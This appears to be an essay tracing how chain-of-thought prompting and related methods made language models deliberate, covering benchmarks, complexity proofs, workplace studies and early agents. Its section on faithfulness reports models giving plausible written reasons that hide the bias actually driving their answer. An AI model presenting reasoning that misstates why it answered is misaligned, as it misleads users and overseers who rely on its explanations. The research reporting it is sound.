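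The researchers found that even a minimal world model made the text more coherent and consistent. In a second task, following instructions, they required the system's planned actions to lead to the goal location it had predicted. This also improved performance, especially when there was little training data. However, such a checker can only catch errors about things it represents, so a list of locations can't help when a story contradicts itself about who is angry with whom.

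*Show Your Work* (2021) used a simpler method, the *scratchpad*, in which the language model itself writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This might help with a problem like addition, where the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 2768 + 4231 is 6999, but 2768 + 4232 is 7000. A model that answers directly has to produce that first digit in a single forward pass, so it must in effect work out all the carries at once.

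With a scratchpad, the model can start from the right, as a child does at school. For 2768 + 4575, the working might look like this:

| Step | Sum for the column | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 + 7 + 1 = 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 |

The model then reads the digits from the last step to the first and answers 7343. Each step is an addition that a model of that time could do easily, with the carry written down for the next step. Longer numbers require more steps, but the steps don't get harder.

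The researchers also tested scratchpads on polynomials, with the model working out each term separately. To evaluate 2*x*³ − 3*x*² + *x* − 5 at *x* = 3, it would write 54, −27, 3 and −5, and then add them to get 25. They gave a 137-billion-parameter model four worked examples in its prompt, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 polynomials. Both models did clearly better with the scratchpad than when they answered directly.

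This is good evidence that the same network can do more when it has somewhere to keep intermediate results. But people already had an exact method for these problems, and the examples showed it to the model, so the results left open whether written steps would help when nobody had supplied the method. In 2022, other researchers applied the idea to word problems and called it chain-of-thought prompting.

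### What each diagnosis would have had developers build

Booch and colleagues wanted a controller that would switch from fast, intuitive methods to slow ones if the fast ones found no solution, if a mistake would be dangerous, or if somebody needed an explanation. To do this, the system would need some estimate of its own abilities. They left most of the design open, including whether a machine's slow thinking had to be sequential, since a computer could follow several lines of reasoning at once. Their proposal would look unnecessary if a single network learned to decide how long to think.

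Chollet sketched a program search for ARC. Developers would first write a small programming language with commands for basic ideas, such as "find the objects" or "reflect this shape". For each puzzle, the system would generate candidate programs, keep those that turn every example input into the right output, and submit the answers from the three most promising. With 50 commands, there are about 16 billion programs of six commands, so the system would probably need a good way of choosing which programs to try, as a chess program does with moves. Chollet proposed reusing pieces of programs that had solved earlier puzzles.

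Marcus called for hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation. In ordinary software, a rule such as *y* = *x* + 2 works for every number, including ones the program has never processed, and he thought networks needed this property. He proposed that developers first build the hybrid architecture, then large stores of knowledge (some of it built in), then tools for reasoning, and finally ways to form cognitive models from text or video. He counted AlphaGo as a successful hybrid because of its explicit search tree.

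Bengio wanted many of the same abilities without adding symbolic AI. TechTalks reports that he rejected the word "hybrid" when a listener applied it to his approach. He thought systems based on hand-written rules learn too little from data and handle uncertainty badly. He and Marcus had debated that same month, and Marcus recalls Bengio accepting one built-in assumption because it took only three lines of code, but worrying about adding many more.

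Bengio himself proposed a network with a bottleneck. It would select a few items at a time from everything it represents, much as a person can hold only a few things in mind. He argued that this suits how the world works, because people can often predict well from very few facts, as in "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". A network that stores the rule about dropping separately from its information about balls can apply the rule to a phone.

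Bengio (2021), in *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, reported early results on small problems. In one test, an agent had to find a goal in a maze of four connected rooms while seeing only part of the maze. A network whose modules communicated through a small shared workspace succeeded 96% of the time, against 62% to 72% for three other designs. These gains might not have carried over to larger problems.

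In the same lecture, he proposed that a system should learn a model of the world and try out actions in it before acting. An internal policy would choose what to imagine, which he equated with thinking, and the results would train a fast policy for acting. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search in a similar way, but this system would have to learn its simulator because nobody could give it the rules.

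*Show Your Work* used ordinary networks and changed only what they wrote before answering, so it required none of this. If that approach turned out to be enough, Bengio would have been right that networks lacked slow, sequential thinking but wrong that they needed a new design to acquire it. Whether Marcus was right would be less clear. A network that became reliable without any symbolic machinery would contradict him, but his defenders could reply that written steps are symbols, and that a model writing "there are now four frogs" is keeping the kind of record he asked for.

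## 2022: chain-of-thought prompting and why writing out steps helps

The scratchpad experiments had given the model an exact method for each kind of problem. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google tried a looser approach in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the working in ordinary sentences, and left the model to find the steps for each new problem. They called the written steps a chain of thought.

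### Eight worked examples

Here is the paper's opening illustration, slightly reworded. Each prompt contains a solved example and a new question, and the two differ only in how the example is answered.

| | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger owns 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many does he have? | The same |
| Example answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
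| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples. It used 20 for lunch and bought 6. How many are there now? | The same |
| Model's answer | The answer is 27. | The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, which left 23 − 20 = 3. It bought 6, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

For the tests, the researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. PaLM, Google's largest language model, improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems. The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned and combined with a verifier.

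Smaller models did not benefit:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

Wei and colleagues put the threshold at which chain-of-thought prompting helps at around 100 billion parameters, but they also report a 20-point gain for PaLM at 62 billion. The threshold may also be less sharp than it looks, because steady improvement on single steps can produce a jump in the share of whole problems solved. On four-step problems, a model that gets each step right 45% of the time would solve 4%, one at 74% would solve 30%, and one at 87% would solve 57%. These results are close to the three PaLM scores with chains of thought.

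The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. The largest PaLM model scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with either prompt, but chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of problems that needed several operations.

### One sentence, or forty attempts

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no worked examples, so their method is a form of zero-shot prompting. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the question and the reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as the answer.

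Adding one generic sentence to the prompt raised the GSM8K score of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM's score rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. Giving text-davinci-002 eight solved examples without any working raised its score to only 15.6%, while eight examples with working raised it to 48.7%.

Some of this paper's scores for direct answers are misleadingly low. In one test, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, so guessing should give about 50%. Without steps, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% with one phrase prompting for the answer and 53.8% with another, which suggests that many of its failures were due to format. On GSM8K, changing the phrase moved the scores by about two points at most, so format can't explain the gain from writing out steps there.

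In both papers the model wrote one chain per problem, choosing the most probable token each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model write 40 chains per problem with some randomness and took the most common final answer. With the same eight examples and no further training, PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, averaged over ten runs.

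Voting helps when a model's wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. Out of 40 attempts, about 16 will give the right answer and about four will give each wrong one, so the vote almost always succeeds. If the model instead makes the same mistake half the time, voting makes that mistake more likely to be the final answer than it would be in a single attempt. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, and sampling 40 chains uses about 40 times as much inference compute as sampling one.

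### Why a written step helps

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. The network can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to run the layers in order. One forward pass, a single run through all the layers, can therefore include a huge amount of arithmetic, but the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another, each using the result of the last.

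Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass starts again from the bottom layer with that token in its input. The first layer can then use a result that took the whole stack to compute. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

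Tracking swapped cups shows the difference. Five cups stand in a row, with balls A to E under them, and someone swaps two cups at a time:

| Swap | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| 2 and 4 | B | D | C | A | E |
| 1 and 5 | E | D | C | A | B |
| 3 and 4 | E | D | A | C | B |

Ball A ends up in position 3. The first swap moves it to position 2, the second moves it to position 4, and the last moves it to position 3, so each of these moves depends on where the previous one left the ball. As with the carries in long addition, a model that writes out each row needs only the previous row and the next swap, while a model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps in a single pass.

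The network could shorten the work by combining swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement while it combines 3 and 4 into another, then combining the results, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a deep network could in principle track a long game without writing anything. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and for five or more cups nobody knows how to avoid that. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses this puzzle to study state tracking in general, because researchers can convert any other problem in the same family into it.

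In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a version of the puzzle that requires combining a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than picking one of five at random. The models could solve the task when they wrote the running result after each rearrangement.

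Worked steps also give a model more to learn from, which alone might explain the difference. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back as input. These models did worse than the ones that wrote steps, and the gap was largest for shallow networks. A model therefore seems to benefit from reading back its own results, apart from having more to learn from.

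Larger models show the same pattern. In *Statler* (2023), a later version of GPT-3 plays a game with three cups and one ball. The model did best when prompted to state the ball's position immediately after each swap, and the advantage of this method over the other prompts grew with the number of swaps. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), which uses videos of cups, a correct answer from Google's Gemini 3 Pro lists all five swaps in order before it names the cup.

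### What the proofs establish

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, *n*. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*, as the pairing shortcut for the cups requires. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*.

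Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute for a given number of intermediate tokens:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups |
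| Up to a power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The result in the first row comes from earlier work, including some by the same researchers. The proof for the larger classes shows how a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens.

Li and colleagues explain why a very short chain adds so little. Ten tokens with two possible values each can form only 1,024 chains. A wide, shallow circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one consistent with what the network would have written. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many chains to try.

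Feng and colleagues proved a similar contrast for two school mathematics tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations, both in a simplified number system with finitely many values. If a transformer has a fixed depth and its width grows no faster than a power of *n*, it cannot correctly answer sufficiently long inputs of some kinds without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer that writes out the steps can solve expressions of any length with five layers and systems of equations of any length with four.

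These results depend on several assumptions:

- They treat the network's internal numbers as having "log precision", which means that the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the length of the text. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is similar at realistic lengths. Li and colleagues assumed fixed precision and found that a transformer without steps is then weaker still.
- The claim that a transformer can't track the cups in one pass assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
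- To show that transformers can reach P, Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention (the operation that brings in information from other tokens) and small changes to the standard design. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists a newer result that the usual softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine, given a chain of unlimited length.
- Li and colleagues showed that *T* written tokens can imitate any circuit of *T* gates, with one token for each gate. Their result allows a different network for each input length, whereas a developer has to use one network for all of them.

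A bound such as "a power of *n*" also gives little idea of how much computation is needed. For an input of 1,000 tokens, *n*² steps would require a million forward passes. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for polynomially many steps is probably impractical.

### A network that could do it, and one that learns to

The proofs show that suitable settings of a network's parameters exist, but not that training finds them, let alone training on ordinary text. The Google researchers' last-letter task gives some idea of the difference between what a network could compute and what a trained one does. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the names in the prompt's examples all had two words. With chains of thought, the largest PaLM was almost perfect on new two-word names, but scored 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four, whereas a program that applied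 the rule would get them all right. Still, without the chains PaLM got none of the longer names right.

Small models trained for one task can do better. Feng and colleagues found that their models that wrote out steps generalised well to problems longer than those in training, whereas models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. The format of the steps may matter as well. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) compares several ways of writing down swaps of five objects. It warns that models can have difficulty learning even here with standard training, because a few tokens decide whether the answer is right and many others are routine.

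The depth argument also explains less about the 2022 results than it might seem to from the proofs. The apple problem needs only two dependent operations, and a large transformer has dozens of layers. The three-cup problem is also easier in theory than the five-cup one, because known shortcuts keep it within TC⁰. When a large model fails on such problems, it is probably because it learned each step separately but never learned to do them all within one pass. The limit on depth becomes decisive for long problems.

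### Other explanations

Wei and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the gain with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answers only and 14.3% with chains of thought. When prompted to write a row of dots instead of steps, it scored 6.4%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the gain didn't come simply from making relevant knowledge easier to access. When it wrote only an equation, it scored 5.4%, although equations did help on easier problem sets.

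The dots failed, as expected from the depth argument. They let the network do more computation in parallel, but they do not lengthen the sequence of dependent steps, because a dot carries no result from one pass to the next.

Later work shows that this extra room for computation can help. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) summarises two experiments in which training enabled models to use it. Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on specially constructed data until they could use meaningless filler in place of a chain of thought. Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with "pause" tokens and improved their scores on several benchmarks.

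Jang and colleagues inserted spaces, full stops and other filler into prompts for models with no such training. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved by up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Larger models gained much less, and with more than 1,024 filler tokens accuracy usually fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing gives. The 12.4-point gain was the best result from many combinations of filler type and amount, so it probably overstates what a user could expect. Filler seems to have a real effect, but one much too small to explain the gains on GSM8K.

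A second explanation is that the model imitates the form of worked solutions. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a chain of thought is a constraint that makes the model reproduce patterns of reasoning from its training text. It predicts that the method will generalise poorly and can produce convincing but fallacious arguments. The best evidence for this explanation is a finding that Li and colleagues cite from Boshi Wang and co-authors and from Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh: worked examples in a prompt can help even when their steps are incorrect. If so, the examples help mainly by getting the model to write out steps.

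But form alone can't produce the right answer to a new problem. Wei and colleagues found that small models also imitated the form, but wrote fluent chains that made no sense and often did worse as a result. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that led to correct answers, and judged the reasoning sound in all but one or two. The larger models must therefore have been filling in the pattern with steps that suited the problem. Wei and colleagues left open whether that counts as reasoning, which is partly a question of definition. If the imitation account is right, the method should fail on problems unlike any in the training text, and researchers can test that.

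*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises another theory, proposed by Prystawski, Li and Goodman, that a chain of thought moves through related ideas between the question and the answer. Training text might mention a composer alongside her home town, and the town alongside its river, but never the composer alongside the river. A model has no direct association to use when someone asks which river runs through the composer's home town, but it has learned both links, and writing down the name of the town connects them.

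This would explain why steps help on short problems such as the one about apples, where depth shouldn't be the obstacle. It also fits LaMDA's failure when the reasoning came last, because the model has to write out the link before it answers. The theory is compatible with the depth argument, which concerns how many connections a model can follow in a single pass rather than which ones it has learned.

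### Whether the steps are the real reasons

A chain of thought can improve an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Researchers call such a chain unfaithful. Turpin, Michael and colleagues documented the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* describes their finding as a tendency for models to drift towards biases they already have or that the prompt has induced. For instance, if the correct option in every worked example is (A), a model may choose (A) and write a plausible argument for it that never mentions the pattern.

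Even in math problems, the model sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go indoors. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number left without subtracting. Wei and colleagues classed this as correct by chance and warned that such luck is much more common in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers.

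On the other hand, the written steps do affect the answer. Jang and colleagues report that performance fell when Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced chains of thought with filler. A reader who checks the steps can catch a wrong calculation, but can't assume that they include everything that influenced the answer.

### An ability the models already had

Wei and colleagues did not train any model for their paper. They concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do, and Kojima and colleagues wrote about knowledge "hidden" inside large models. OpenAI was already offering text-davinci-002 to outside users, who could have gotten most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by adding one sentence to their prompts.

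Adding the steps immediately raised PaLM's score on GSM8K to roughly three times what it had been. The same network can answer with or without deliberation, just as a Go program can play with or without search, so differences in knowledge or grasp of language can't explain the gain. If deliberation was the missing ingredient, we would expect such a gain on a test that depends mostly on reasoning.

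The remaining errors also fit the six-skill model, in which the other skills limit what better reasoning can achieve. Giving PaLM a calculator for the arithmetic in its chains of thought raised its score only from 56.9% to 58.6%. When the researchers read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter version, they attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and seven to other causes.

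However, the prompt could only draw out an ability that training had already given the model. Wang and colleagues gave the same eight examples to two OpenAI models from the same series. With a single chain per problem, code-davinci-001 scored 14.6% on GSM8K and code-davinci-002 scored 60.1%. Whatever OpenAI had changed between the two versions raised the score by about 45 points, more than PaLM gained from chains of thought. The choice of prompt matters as much when looking for a jump in scores plotted by release date, since the same PaLM model could appear at 18% or 57% depending on the prompt.

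## 2022–2023: whether language models became more useful in practice

By May 2022, OpenAI's customers could make text-davinci-002 several times better at word problems by adding one sentence to the prompt. But the use of language models grew quickly mainly after OpenAI released a free chatbot half a year later. If a lack of deliberation was the main thing keeping the models from being useful, we might expect use to have taken off sooner. Early workplace studies also found large gains on tasks where writing out steps probably makes little difference.

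### What changed, and when

| Date | Event | What was new for users |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub opens a preview of Copilot | Code suggestions inside the programmer's editor |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting | A better way to write prompts |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues add "Let's think step by step" | Much of the same gain from one sentence |
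| June 2022 | GitHub releases Copilot to everyone | A subscription open to all |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A free chat window and a model tuned for conversation |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | A more capable model |

GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines while a programmer types. More than 1.2 million developers had used the preview, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022). In June 2022, GitHub (2022) announced the general release at $10 a month. Copilot was then generating 27% of its users' code, and within eight months GitHub (2022) put the share at 46%. These are the seller's own figures, and code that a programmer accepts may save little time. Copilot was attracting users before the first chain-of-thought paper, and it continued the code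 at the cursor without reasoning in writing first, so its early growth can't have come from chain-of-thought prompting.

ChatGPT spread much more widely. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. By then, 70% had heard of ChatGPT and 32% had used it. Among participants the researchers had not introduced to ChatGPT, 18% said two weeks later that they had used it at work in the past week, and 27% said so after two months. GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but use was already spreading, so we can't attribute the increase to the new model. The participants came from an online survey platform, so they were probably quicker to try a chatbot than most professionals.

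Because OpenAI changed the price, the interface and the tuning at once with ChatGPT, we can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most. Most potential users would never have heard of chain-of-thought prompting, so the slow response to it doesn't show that people had no use for deliberation. Studies of people at work are better evidence.

### Three studies of people at work

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested Copilot in May and June 2022. They recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automatic tests, and the researchers paid more for faster work. Thirty-five people in each group finished. The finishers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

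That figure is imprecise because the study had so few participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The task was routine and self-contained, and the researchers didn't examine the quality of the code beyond the tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a later review, gives some support by describing a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which programmers with Copilot completed tasks 42% faster. At ZoomInfo, developers accepted a third of Copilot's suggestions, but the tool struggled with logic specific to their field.

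Noy and Zhang gave marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and introduced half of them to ChatGPT between the two. Experienced professionals graded the results without knowing who had used it. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%. The quality of the ChatGPT group's work was 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained most in quality, while those who had done well mainly saved time.

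In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT did most of the writing. A third of the treatment group reported submitting its first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and longer editing did not lead to higher grades. Graders scored raw ChatGPT output as highly as the work of the people who had used it.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm as it gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. The number of problems an agent resolved per hour rose by 15% on average (14% in the 2023 draft) and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. The study measured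 ordinary work at a much larger scale than the other two studies, though it was not a randomised trial.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an AI assistant improved interactions with customers but not the resolution of their problems. The assistant also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Whether written steps would have helped

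Step-by-step reasoning probably contributed little to these gains. Copilot completed code directly, and a press release or a reply to a customer requires little reasoning beforehand. The few hundred forward passes needed to write 300 words produce the answer itself, not reasoning that precedes it.

In the customer-support study, the gains seem to have come largely from knowledge. When software failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant still resolved more problems than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned from it. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the system learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to others.

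In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated where written steps help. They searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 such comparisons. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

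Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions gave much the same result. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The steps made little difference on common-sense questions, such as where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (2023) had already found that chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably improve answers to such questions.

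Sprague and colleagues also asked which part of the work the steps improve. If someone says 48 people came to a party, overstating the number by 20%, planning means setting up the calculation 48 / 1.2 to find the true number, and execution means getting 40. The researchers had models write such plans as short programs, or as logical formulas for logic puzzles. The models then answered directly from the plan, worked through it in steps, or passed it to a separate program to execute. Having a plan explained little of the gain over direct answers. Working through the plan in steps helped much more, but the separate program did better still in most cases.

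This is compatible with the finding that a calculator added less than two points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, because the calculator only corrected the arithmetic in PaLM's written steps, whereas here a program executed the whole plan. Sprague and colleagues also included logic puzzles and a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, both of which make execution harder.

After their first few weeks with ChatGPT, people in Noy and Zhang's experiment reported using it for recommendation letters, replies to customers, brainstorming, rough drafts and editing. Few of these tasks resemble those where Sprague and colleagues found large gains. Most of those who did not find it useful at work said it lacked knowledge of their company, products or customers, which more reasoning could not have supplied.

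Programming is different because code is symbolic and a programmer often has to trace what it will do. Copilot might well have been more useful if it had reasoned first, but Peng and colleagues did not test this. We also can't infer much about long projects from Sprague and colleagues' work, because most of their questions had short answers and their experiments mostly left out long-horizon planning, where a model has to choose a long series of actions.

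### Bard and the first agent loops

In June 2023, Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) announced in *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* that Google's chatbot Bard would write and run code in the background when a question seemed to need it. They cited Kahneman's book, described language models as operating "purely under System 1", and compared ordinary computer code to System 2. The slow thinking took place outside the model, unlike in chain-of-thought prompting.

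One example is finding the prime factors of 15,683,615. The number ends in 5, so 5 is a factor, but finding the others may take hundreds of trial divisions. A program does this almost instantly, while a model that writes out each division could make a mistake in any of them. The model therefore plans the calculation and a program executes it, as in the experiments of Sprague and colleagues.

Google reported that the change improved Bard's accuracy by about 30% on "computation-based word and math problems" in its internal test sets. Google gave no starting score, so we can't tell whether accuracy rose from, say, 50% to 65% or from 50% to 80%. The figure also doesn't measure how often users asked such questions. Krawczyk and Subramanya warned that Bard might fail to write code when it should, or might write code that was wrong.

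AutoGPT, an open-source program released at the end of March 2023, was designed to make GPT-4 carry out whole projects without supervision. The user gave it a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report. The program then prompted the model for its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command, such as searching the web or saving a file. It ran the command, added the result to the prompt and prompted the model again.

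AutoGPT attracted a lot of attention, but users soon complained that it repeated searches, lost track of what it had done, and ran up charges without finishing. These reports were mostly anecdotal, but small errors do add up over a long task. If each step independently has a 98% chance of success, a 50-step task will succeed only about 36% of the time.

GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning at every step in AutoGPT, so written reasoning was clearly not enough. In the six-skill model, AutoGPT was also weak at keeping track of a long job and judging when it was done. But someone who still thought deliberation was the missing ingredient could reply that GPT-4's few sentences of planning were a poor version of it, and that better reasoning would have caught more of the errors.

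### Steps that nobody asked for

Deliberation may also have reached users without anyone announcing it. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 150 puzzles modelled on the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. Their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, was later revised to include GPT-4. In one puzzle, the number of bats in a cave doubles daily and they fill the cave in 60 days, and the model has to say how long they take to fill half of it. The correct answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

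| | Correct | Answers with written steps | Correct when told not to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | Almost none | Not tested |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 0% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 97% | No significant change |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 85% | 88% |

The older model gave the tempting wrong answer 80% of the time, more often than people did. ChatGPT usually avoided it and usually wrote out its reasoning without being asked. At first sight, ChatGPT seemed to give its users the System 2 deliberation that had been missing.

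But the last column suggests that written steps were a small part of the improvement, and that other changes OpenAI had made to the model mattered more. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT stopped writing steps but still solved most of the puzzles it had solved before. When they had the older model use algebra, it wrote steps every time, but its score rose only from 5% to 28% because many of its solutions were badly planned or contained mistakes.

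*Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) reports Kosinski's view that the models' intuitions may be better than ours. But ChatGPT may simply have seen enough puzzles of the cave type in training to learn that the answer is always the total time minus one unit. After seeing seven solved examples, the older model got 92% of these puzzles right without any steps.

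That explanation works less well for another test in the study, which used 50 questions that had no common formula but each contained a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The older model noticed the error 18% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. The chat models wrote no chains of thought on this test. Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because OpenAI had disclosed little about the training. They thought a larger model was unlikely to explain the rise from 18% to 74%, and suggested that training on human feedback and conversations may have contributed.

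Step-by-step reasoning may still have contributed during training, as search did for AlphaGo Zero. If ChatGPT was trained on many worked solutions, it may have learned to give directly some answers that an earlier model could reach only in steps. A test that forbids steps when the model answers would not detect this.

The chat models also seemed to adjust the length of their answers to suit the question. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) found that ChatGPT, when told only to calculate, wrote out steps for long expressions and answered easy ones directly. Its overall accuracy was 66% when it was told to solve the equation step by step and 74% without that instruction. Booch and colleagues had proposed a separate controller to decide when a system should think slowly, and a tuned language model was already doing a crude version of this by itself.

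In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, asking each question 25 times under each condition. For the five ordinary chat models, "Think step by step" generally gave better average results than an instruction to answer directly, with gains of up to 13.5%. But it also made some models less consistent, and they occasionally missed questions they would otherwise have got right every time. When given neither instruction, many models still wrote out some reasoning.

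The other three models had been trained to reason before answering. The same instruction improved two of them by about 3% and made the third about 3% worse, and they took 20% to 80% longer to answer. These results show only that asking for deliberation was losing value, though the report's title could suggest that deliberation itself was. Users gained less from the instruction because the models already did most of that deliberation without being asked.

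So deliberation probably entered products from late 2022, though not as a visible feature. Someone who pasted a mathematics problem into ChatGPT could get a worked solution without knowing about chain-of-thought prompting, and some of the growth in use may be due to that. Worked steps can't explain much of the time people saved on press releases, though, and even on trick questions ChatGPT kept most of its advantage without them. Measuring how much the steps helped at work would have required giving people the same chatbot with and without them, which none of the three workplace studies did.

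## 2022–2024: why researchers still said deliberation was missing

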